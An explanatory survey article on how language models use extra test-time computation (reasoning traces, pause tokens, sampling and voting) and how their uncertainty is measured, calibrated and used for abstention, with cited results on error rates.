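# Slowing language model responses when outputs are uncertain: deliberation mechanisms and their effect on error rates

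## What it means for a language model to slow down

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question by continuing a text. It takes in the question as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats. By default it starts answering immediately, and when it lacks the right answer it often produces a plausible false one, which researchers call a hallucination. One family of remedies makes the model do extra computation before it answers, usually by writing intermediate text. Engineers call this test-time compute or inference scaling, and a more general word is deliberation. Another remedy is to let the model decline to answer. The two remedies interact, and much of the confusion over whether slower models make fewer mistakes comes from failing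 to distinguish them.

### Delay and computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through the whole stack once, which is called a forward pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines this process as a function that takes in tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. The function then runs again on the text with one more token added. Time is not an input to this function, so if a server holds a question for thirty seconds before passing it on, the model computes the same probabilities as it would have without the wait. The delay may affect how a user feels about the answer, but it cannot change how likely the answer is to be wrong.

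The amount of computation per token is also close to fixed. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a forward pass takes roughly 2N + 2·L·n·d arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables, L the number of layers, n the length of the text the model is reading and d the width of its internal vectors. Only n changes during a conversation, and its term stays small as long as d is well above n/12. For a model of standard shape with a width of 4,096, the second term equals the first at about 49,000 tokens. A token late in a very long text therefore takes more computation than an early one, but the increase depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) criticizes the fact that a common word in a predictable place gets as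 many layers as a rare word in a strange one.

*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) lists several designs that vary the number of layers from token to token, including CALM, D-LLM, FlexiDepth and AdaPonderLM. FlexiDepth adds a small router to an already trained model, and its developers report that formulaic tokens often need only a few layers while uncertain ones need more. However, according to *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), most large models use the same amount of computation for every token, and researchers rarely test the adaptive designs on tasks where they know which tokens are hard.

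If a model does about the same amount of computation for each token, it can do more by generating more tokens. *CODA* (2026) treats the length of the generated text as a practical proxy for computation. Length is a better proxy than time, because a faster chip shortens the wait without reducing the computation, and sampling sixty-four answers in parallel takes about as long as sampling one but requires far more computation. Token counts are most useful for comparing responses from the same model, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

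Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?* likens the extra computation to making an exam open-book rather than extending the time limit. The comparison fits systems that run a program to check the model's code, because the check adds information from outside the model, but it does not fit a model that only writes more text before answering a closed-book question, one it must answer without search or documents.

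### Ways to add computation

The most common method is to have the model write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before its final answer. Asked for 29 + 57 directly, a model must work out the carry and the first digit of 86 in a single forward pass. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out the schoolbook procedure in a "scratchpad": 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Each digit the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the model can use earlier results without recomputing them. The models trained on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without the scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with it did better than smaller ones. Among models trained to evaluate polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. In one case it lowered accuracy. With only 374 programming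 tasks to learn from, a model that traced Python programs line by line got 5% of the outputs right, against 10% for one that answered directly. Presumably a trace helps little if the model has not learned to write it correctly.

Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the written steps matter. Within one forward pass, the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. If the model writes T intermediate tokens, that limit rises to T, because each token feeds a result back into the first layer. They prove that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can compute only the narrow class of functions that very shallow circuits can handle. With T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, however, the model gains nothing beyond the narrow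 class. These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute and do not show that training will find it. In the accompanying experiments, though, small transformers behaved as predicted. On three tasks thought to need serial work, such as composing long chains of permutations, they needed great depth or failed when answering directly, but succeeded at modest depth when they wrote out the steps.

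In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether extra tokens help regardless of their content. They prompted models to write only dots before answering, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did about as well as with no dots. The architecture suggests why. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Blank steps therefore add room for parallel work without lengthening the longest possible chain of operations. The models also had no practice with dots, and later researchers have studied whether training can teach a model to use blank steps, as in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) and in work on "pause tokens".

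The remaining methods use the added computation to produce further complete answers. The model can revise its first answer or start again, or the system can sample several answers independently and keep the most frequent one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results for o1, the company's first model trained to write long reasoning traces. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of problems with one answer each, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI reports a smaller gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the 64-answer vote raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0% and slightly lowered it on the biology questions. Voting helps when the model's most common answer is right but a single sample sometimes misses it. If the most common answer is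 wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select it. Jacob Andreas of MIT told Scientific American that the various techniques all add computation at test time and "share basically no other technical features", which is a good reason to distrust any single conclusion about "thinking longer".

Developers control the length of a trace with a thinking budget, a limit or target for the number of tokens in it. Some products call this setting reasoning effort. Researchers also impose lengths from outside the model, a technique called budget forcing. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), a program counts the tokens in the trace and, at about 95% of the budget, begins to raise the probability of the marker that ends the thinking. At the limit, the program inserts the marker itself, and the model has to answer. To lengthen a trace, the program inserts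 the word "wait" when the model is about to stop, at most once. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) instead suppresses the end marker and appends "Wait" repeatedly, in one variant until the trace reaches an exact token count. Both methods extend traces that the model would have ended, so the results may not apply to traces that a model extends without intervention.

### From adaptive computation time to reasoning models

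The idea of letting a network control how long it computes is older than the transformer. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a "halting unit" to networks that process a sequence step by step. After each internal update, the unit emits a number between 0 and 1. The network keeps updating until those numbers add up to nearly 1, then outputs an average of its intermediate results, weighted by the same numbers. Graves penalized each update during training because the network would otherwise use as many as it could. When the task was to determine whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones, networks without the halting unit were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the unit and a low enough penalty, the error fell below 5%. The same mechanism brought no large gain in predicting Wikipedia text character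 by character. Nye and colleagues cite this work, but they changed the task instead of the network, so that the model could write for as long as it needed. Wei and colleagues then showed that very large models need no special training for this, only a few worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on grade-school word problems more than doubled for the largest models, while the gain on one-step problems was tiny or negative. Adding an instruction to the prompt can also improve accuracy. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, recounts a test in which GPT-3 solved under 5% of a set of trick puzzles, and about 30% once the prompt included "Let's use algebra to solve this problem". Reasoning models, beginning with o1 in September 2024, are trained to work through problems before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful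 attempts, to teach o1 to try other approaches and correct its own mistakes, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the time the model spent thinking.

### Confidence, calibration and declining to answer

A model that works longer only when it is unsure needs a numerical measure of its uncertainty. Confidence is the probability that a given answer is right, either read from the model or stated by it. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In the standard example, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

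Three measures are in common use.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by confidence, say 0.8 to 0.9, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Zero is perfect.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
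- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

They can disagree badly. Take three imaginary models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Confidence the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
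|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold or reconsider. The model in the last row has the worst calibration error, yet a cut-off at 85% would remove all its mistakes. Its Brier score is also better than the first model's. This illustrates the warning by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, that a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration, because the score also reflects how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

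A high AUROC can also mislead. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) reports a few multiple-choice tests on which models without reasoning training had a higher AUROC than reasoning models. The models without reasoning training gave 95% confidence when their own answer appeared among the options. When it did not, they picked the nearest option and gave 85%. The options hinted at whether their answer was right, so two confidence levels were enough to rank their answers fairly well.

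Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know". In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) say a model may abstain because the question has no answer, because the model doesn't know the answer, or because answering may do harm. Only the model's ignorance bears directly on confidence. They also note that abstention can be partial, as when a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents a set of 4,326 short factual questions and grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect however much the model hedges it. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers.

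### Three counts for every hundred questions

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in a fast mode and a slow mode. The numbers are invented.

| | Fast mode | Slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong | 20 | 38 |
| Declined | 40 | 20 |
| Coverage | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy (share of all questions) | 40% | 42% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 67% | 52.5% |

The slow mode gave twenty more answers than the fast mode, for a net gain of two right answers and eighteen wrong ones. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy over all questions therefore puts the slow mode ahead, even though its wrong answers nearly doubled and only about half of the answers it gives are right. Judging whether slowing down reduces errors requires the counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions. Even these totals don't show how results changed on individual questions. They would be the same if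 the slow mode had correctly answered twelve questions that the fast mode did not, but missed ten that the fast mode got right.

Which mode is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. By that rule the fast mode totals 40 − 60τ and the slow mode 42 − 80τ. The two are equal at τ = 0.1, where a wrong answer loses one ninth of what a right answer earns, and the fast mode scores higher at any larger τ. Plain accuracy corresponds to τ = 0, with no penalty for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this style of grading is a large part of why models guess.

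Real scores can look much like the invented ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini gets 24% of SimpleQA questions right, gets 75% wrong and declines 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right, gets 26% wrong and declines 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate across all questions, but it is right on only 24% of the questions it answers, compared with 46% for the newer one. Both are reasoning models, so the comparison shows the effect of willingness to guess but not the effect of thinking time. Earlier SimpleQA results on thinking time differ from the invented example. The models that spend longer thinking, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o did. OpenAI suggested that the models may use the extra reasoning to recognise when they do not know an answer.

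## How a model's uncertainty is measured

A system can measure a model's uncertainty in four main ways. It can read the probabilities the model computes for each token, sample several answers and check whether they agree, ask the model how sure it is, or apply a classifier to the model's internal activations. These methods differ widely in the computation and model access they require, and they often identify different answers as uncertain.

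### Token probabilities

A model already computes token probabilities, so reading them adds almost no computation. However, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside users of commercial models often have no access to them.

The simplest measure is the top probability, that of the likeliest token. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate, and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when K tokens are equally likely. The two measures can rank the same cases in opposite orders:

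| Distribution over the next token | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One token at 0.7, nine others sharing 0.3 equally | 0.70 | 1.27 |

In the second case, the leading token contributes only 0.25 to the entropy, while the nine unlikely tokens contribute 1.02. A system that pauses when entropy exceeds 1 would pause only in that case, while one that pauses when the top probability falls below 0.6 would pause only on the even split. If the system will output the most likely token regardless, the top probability is a closer measure than entropy of the chance that this token is right.

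Most answers contain several tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks with length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases.

A model's probabilities describe particular strings of words, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" compete for probability although they mean the same thing. Questions with several good answers cause a similar problem. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that a model that spreads its probability evenly over N valid answers gives each only 1/N, so a good answer looks doubtful. Low entropy can mislead too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) observes that models trained to decline produce "I don't know" with low entropy, which makes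 the refusal look like a confident right answer.

### Certainty early and late in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a system must also choose which tokens to score. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4-E4B and Gemma 4-26B-A4B. The researchers sampled 512 traces per question from each model, using 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Their main score, the logit gap, is the difference in log probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over a stretch of text. A wide gap means the model has concentrated its probability on few tokens.

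A score like this can be useful because it averages higher on questions the model usually gets right, or because it is higher for right traces than for wrong ones on the same question. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right and all ten score 1, while only one response to the second is right and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives an AUROC of 0.9, but the score can't help pick out a right response to either question.

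The question-level figures below are C-indices, which give the share of question pairs that the score orders correctly and have the same scale as AUROC. The trace-level figures are AUROCs computed within each question.

| Tokens scored | Ranking questions by difficulty | Ranking right above wrong traces on one question |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
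| Whole trace | 0.740 | 0.615 |

Scores from the first 1,000 tokens, about a tenth of an average trace, can be used to rank questions almost as well as scores from the whole trace, but they don't help in choosing among traces on the same question. Scores from the last 1,000 tokens help modestly with that choice. A right trace scores higher than a wrong one about five times in eight, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.533 for Gemma 4-26B-A4B to 0.683 for Qwen3-8B. The last tokens are also slightly better than the first for ranking questions, so the only advantage of the early tokens is that they are available sooner. Zhou and colleagues used the early tokens to decide how many traces to sample, and engineers have built other triggers on such signals.

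The choice of measure also matters. Entropy and top probability separate right from wrong traces hardly better than chance over the whole trace (0.53), and reach about 0.59 over the last 1,000 tokens. Uncertainty ranks questions well partly because a model always gets some of them right and always gets others wrong. When those questions are excluded, the whole-trace figure for ranking questions falls from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the figure for ranking traces is no longer statistically clear.

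*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite. In models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, correct traces showed higher certainty than incorrect ones from the first steps. The researchers pooled traces from different problems, so easy problems may explain part of the gap. They can't explain all of it, because the researchers also raised accuracy by sampling several versions of each step and keeping the most certain, and most of the gain came from the early steps. However, their traces were short. Three steps of up to 300 tokens can cover much of a solution capped at 1,500 tokens, whereas 1,000 tokens cover only the start of one of the long traces that Zhou and colleagues studied.

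Average certainty over a trace also depends on features of the text that have little to do with correctness. Zhou and colleagues found higher certainty on digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than on ordinary words, and higher certainty on the later pieces of a split word than on the first. A response can therefore look more certain because it contains more numbers. Leaving the digits or the later pieces out of the average gave only small and inconsistent improvements.

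### Disagreement among sampled answers

If a model puts most of its probability on one answer, repeated samples will mostly agree. For multiple-choice or numerical questions, a program can count the answers. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and calculating the entropy of the groups, which is called semantic entropy. An entailment model, a smaller network that predicts whether one statement follows from another, groups two answers together if each follows from the other.

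Suppose ten sampled answers about a composer's birthplace are all worded differently, but seven name Vienna, two Graz and one Linz. Their entropy is 2.30 (ln 10) if each wording is treated as a separate answer, but 0.80 if the answers are grouped by meaning. This version uses the number of answers in each group. The original adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, so it needs those probabilities as well as the samples and the entailment model, as *OpenHalDet* (2026) specifies. Counting doesn't need the probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

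The main drawback of measuring uncertainty by sampling is the computation it requires. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) drew ten samples per question in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, and comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions takes up to 90 entailment checks. With a reasoning model, each sample also includes a reasoning trace, so ten traces of 10,000 tokens add up to 100,000 tokens. By then, the system has already done most of the extra deliberation that the measurement was meant to ration.

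Semantic entropy is often a better signal of uncertainty than token probabilities. Kuan and colleagues tested three models that answer questions about audio recordings. On tests of general understanding and reasoning, semantic entropy and its count-based version usually separated right from wrong answers better than entropy over whole strings did. The advantage was less consistent on tests of hallucination and on unanswerable questions.

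The measured uncertainty also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Semantic entropy does especially poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a difference too small to give an AUROC above 0.58. Samples can also disagree when none of them is wrong, as when a model asked to name a desert animal answers "camel" once and "scorpion" the next time.

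### Stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence takes one line in the prompt and a few tokens of output, and it works on any model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, requesting an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 for each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way to learn, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Brier scores ranged from a best of 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to a worst of 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, while Opus 4.6 used the full range and was right more often when it stated a higher confidence.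 The gap between their Brier scores may not be due only to calibration.

More recent models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100%. On the clean version of the questions, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 averaged 94.5% in the same range and was right 95% of the time, though its accuracy fell to 89% when the evidence was buried.

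The gap is larger on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged at least 50% likely to settle. Its mean estimate was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. This procedure selects for overestimates because it excludes conjectures the model rated below 50%. Still, the conjectures it settled tended to have higher estimates than those it did not. Such a model could use its confidence to decide which problem to try first, but a rule like "stop above 60%" would fail.

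The confidence that small models state may not even rank their answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that the entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. Another method, P(True), combines self-assessment with token probabilities. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "true". This requires one more short query and, like entropy, access to token probabilities.

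### Classifiers trained on activations

Each layer of a transformer turns every token into a vector of numbers, called activations. A classifier, often called a probe, takes one of these vectors, h, and computes σ(w·h + b), where σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b using questions with graded answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains the probe to predict semantic entropy, which requires no graded answers. A trained probe needs only a single forward pass and no repeated samples, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) notes. It also needs access to the model's internals, which limits the method to developers and users of open-weight models.

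*The Confidence Manifold* reports scores of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy reached only 0.58. The ranking is less clear elsewhere. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) read activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On TriviaQA, their probes scored 0.65 to 0.80 on a scale interpreted like AUROC, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for semantic entropy. Such probes are still attractive because a system can use them to decide whether to deliberate before it starts answering.

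A probe learns to detect whatever its training labels mark. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on examples where the researchers had deliberately degraded the model beat an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, while probes trained to spot ambiguous questions beat it in 8.

### Errors made with high confidence

All these methods look for uncertainty, so a system that relies on them to decide when to pause won't pause when the model is confident but wrong. If a model gives a false answer a probability close to 1, the entropy of its output is close to zero, its samples agree, and its stated confidence is usually high.

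In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make confident errors, which they defined as false answers whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of at least 0.95. They asked five models 22,267 factual questions, testing both the base version, trained only to continue text, and the version further trained to follow instructions. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors and the instruction-tuned ones 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

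Most wrong answers fell below the 0.95 threshold. By the paper's figures, confident errors made up between 5% and 16% of each tuned model's mistakes. But for some models, most right answers fell below the threshold too. With the tuned Mistral-7B, reconsidering every answer under 0.95 would mean reconsidering three quarters of all questions, and a quarter of the remaining answers would be wrong.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their results only partly support this. The tuned LLaMA-3-8B made 637 confident errors in its usual chat format and 108 with the plain prompt used for the base model, which made 18. The wording around a question can evidently change a model's confidence a great deal, so a threshold set with one prompt may fail with another.

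They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. But Tomov and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.84 on TriviaQA for three instruction-tuned models. They used a slightly different test, measuring how well semantic entropy tracked the probability of the right answer, but the difference is large enough to doubt that instruction tuning always makes semantic entropy uninformative.

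Classifiers may catch some confident errors, because researchers can include such errors in the training data. But when Huang and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, they found that confident right and wrong answers followed similar paths, both settling only in about the last 15% of the layers. The TruthfulQA results suggest that a trained probe can pick up patterns this conversion misses, though misconceptions and errors about obscure names may produce different activation patterns.

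Comparing different models' responses can help detect errors that one model makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5% of responses on which a model's own samples showed the least uncertainty, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong responses than for right ones. This method requires running more models and cannot detect a mistake that all of them share.

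### Uncertainty in the question itself

A high uncertainty score does not show whether more work would help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, and better information or reasoning can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which extra information cannot improve on a 50% forecast. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites a question about the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. The answer is granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor, so the useful response is to ask which is meant. Uncertainty caused by a missing fact is epistemic, but the model needs to search for the fact because thinking longer cannot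 supply it.

Tomov and colleagues write the total uncertainty as H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p), where p is the model's distribution over answers and p\* is the true one. The first term is the aleatoric part, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the divergence is zero when both are equally valid and ln 2, or about 0.69, when only one is right. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only that distribution can distinguish them. The proof for K answers uses the same argument. The true distribution may equal p, which makes the divergence zero, or it may put everything on the answer with the lowest probability under p, which makes the divergence at least ln K.

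When exactly one answer is right, this problem disappears, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot have put much on the right answer. That explains why the usual tests look so favorable. Tomov and colleagues compared TriviaQA with two sets of questions that have several valid answers, estimating p\* from how often Wikipedia mentions each one. Their results for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct are typical:

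| Signal | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* (several answers) | AmbigQA\* (several answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Activation probe (small network) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The answer distribution alone is not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but a model's activations help a little. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier on middle-layer activations to detect ambiguous questions. It reached an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy, but only 0.60 and 0.56 on two other datasets.

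A model's stated confidence is surprisingly good at identifying bad responses when some questions lack a detail needed to answer them. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one missing a necessary detail. The three models they tested rarely asked for the missing detail and usually picked an interpretation. When the test mixed single-answer questions with questions missing a detail, stated confidence was the best signal for identifying bad responses from Qwen-2.5-14B and the second best for Gemma-3-12B. It helped little when a question had several valid answers.

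The most direct method, used in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), is to generate several clarified versions of a question and compare the model's answers to them. Disagreement between versions suggests that the question is ambiguous, while uncertainty that remains within each version suggests that the source is the model itself. With five clarifications and ten samples each, the model would have to generate fifty answers.

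## Pauses the model requests while writing

The smallest response to uncertainty is to give the model another forward pass before its next word. Researchers do this with pause tokens, which carry no meaning but give the model more positions to compute with. Early versions added the same number of pauses to every question. In a more recent design, the model signals when another pass would help.

### Blank tokens before the answer

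In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added one new token to a model's vocabulary and placed 10 or 50 copies of it after each question. The system ignores the model's output until the model has processed the last copy, which is where the answer begins.

Pause tokens add computation because each layer of a transformer computes one vector for every token. A question of K tokens gives the model K vectors per layer, and M pauses raise that to K + M. The extra vectors can attend to different parts of the question, so the last position can use more intermediate results. The pause token adds only 1,024 parameters to a model with a billion. Goyal and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do some tasks made up of many independent computations only if it has pauses. Unlike written reasoning, however, pauses and dots do not lengthen the longest chain of operations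 the model can perform.

They trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters, with pauses in pretraining (the long first stage, on web text), in fine-tuning on a specific task, in both or in neither. During pretraining, pauses took up a tenth of each sequence, at random positions, and the model was not penalized for failing to predict them. With pauses in both stages, the larger model beat the standard one on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, which asks questions about a supplied passage, but only one point on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. With pauses only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and the GSM8K score fell. Adding periods to an ordinary model's input brought no gain, as Lanham and colleagues also found in 2023. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that models need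 specific, dense supervision to benefit from filler tokens.

On GSM8K, accuracy was highest with ten pauses and fell back to that of the standard model with fifty. Goyal and colleagues used the same number of pauses for every question in a task, and suggested that later work might use the model's confidence to set the number.

### Pauses before unlikely tokens

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning*, use token probabilities to decide where to put pauses. During fine-tuning, they run the model over a worked solution, insert one pause before each of the five tokens with the lowest probability, and train the model on the result. Low probability marks the start and end of equations and the transitions between sentences.

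The researchers tested three models on two sets of math problems and one set of programming problems. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in six of the nine combinations, the same in one and lower in two. The large gains all came from Phi-2, the smallest model, which rose from 51.6% to 56.3% on GSM8K. Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3 8B changed by less than two percentage points on each set. Badly placed pauses can lower accuracy far more than well-placed ones raise it. With pauses at random positions, Phi-2 solved none of the 500 programming problems, and a pause after every word cut Llama's accuracy on one set of math problems from 70.7% to 19.3%.

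It is unclear whether the gains come from extra computation. A pause makes the next token harder to predict during training, so the training puts more weight on tokens that were already difficult. Kim and colleagues compare this to focal loss, an older technique that gives hard examples more weight. The training also leaves the pauses out of what the model has to predict, so the model does not learn to produce them. When the researchers included them, Phi-2's accuracy on GSM8K was 47.2%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same set of tests. Copying pauses from marked-up text seems to be a poor way to learn when to pause.

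### A trained "I don't know" token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave a model a token for expressing uncertainty, with no pause attached. Ordinary training tells the model to put all its probability on the correct next token. Their version moves part of that target to the "I don't know" token whenever the model's favorite is wrong. The part it moves is

λ = ½ · (1 − p_correct / p_top)

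where p_correct is the probability the model gives the correct token and p_top is the probability of its favorite. If the correct token has 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.5, λ is 0.3, so the new target is 70% on the correct token and 30% on "I don't know". Cohen and colleagues call λ an uncertainty factor, but it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. With 0.01 on the correct token and 0.9 on a wrong one, it is 0.49. That is a useful property, since measures such as entropy miss exactly these errors.

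The factor of ½ keeps "I don't know" from becoming a better prediction than the correct token. A second safeguard penalizes any probability on "I don't know" when the model's top prediction is correct. Without the two safeguards, the model learned to output "I don't know" for everything. Even with them, training went badly for the two smallest models, of 70 and 160 million parameters, because the new token's starting probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

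Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens of general text, then tested it on closed-book questions rephrased as sentences to complete. They report precision and recall, from which the three counts follow:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, with the new token | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA, original model | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% |
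| PopQA, with the new token | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

With the trained token, the model gave less than half as many wrong answers on TriviaQA and no fewer right ones. On PopQA, it gave 59 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 15 fewer right ones. Declining to answer whenever sampled answers disagreed kept about as many right answers on both datasets, but left more wrong ones (24.1% on TriviaQA and 9.3% on PopQA) and required several samples per question. However, the trained token is a form of abstention, so the model gets no further chance to find the answer.

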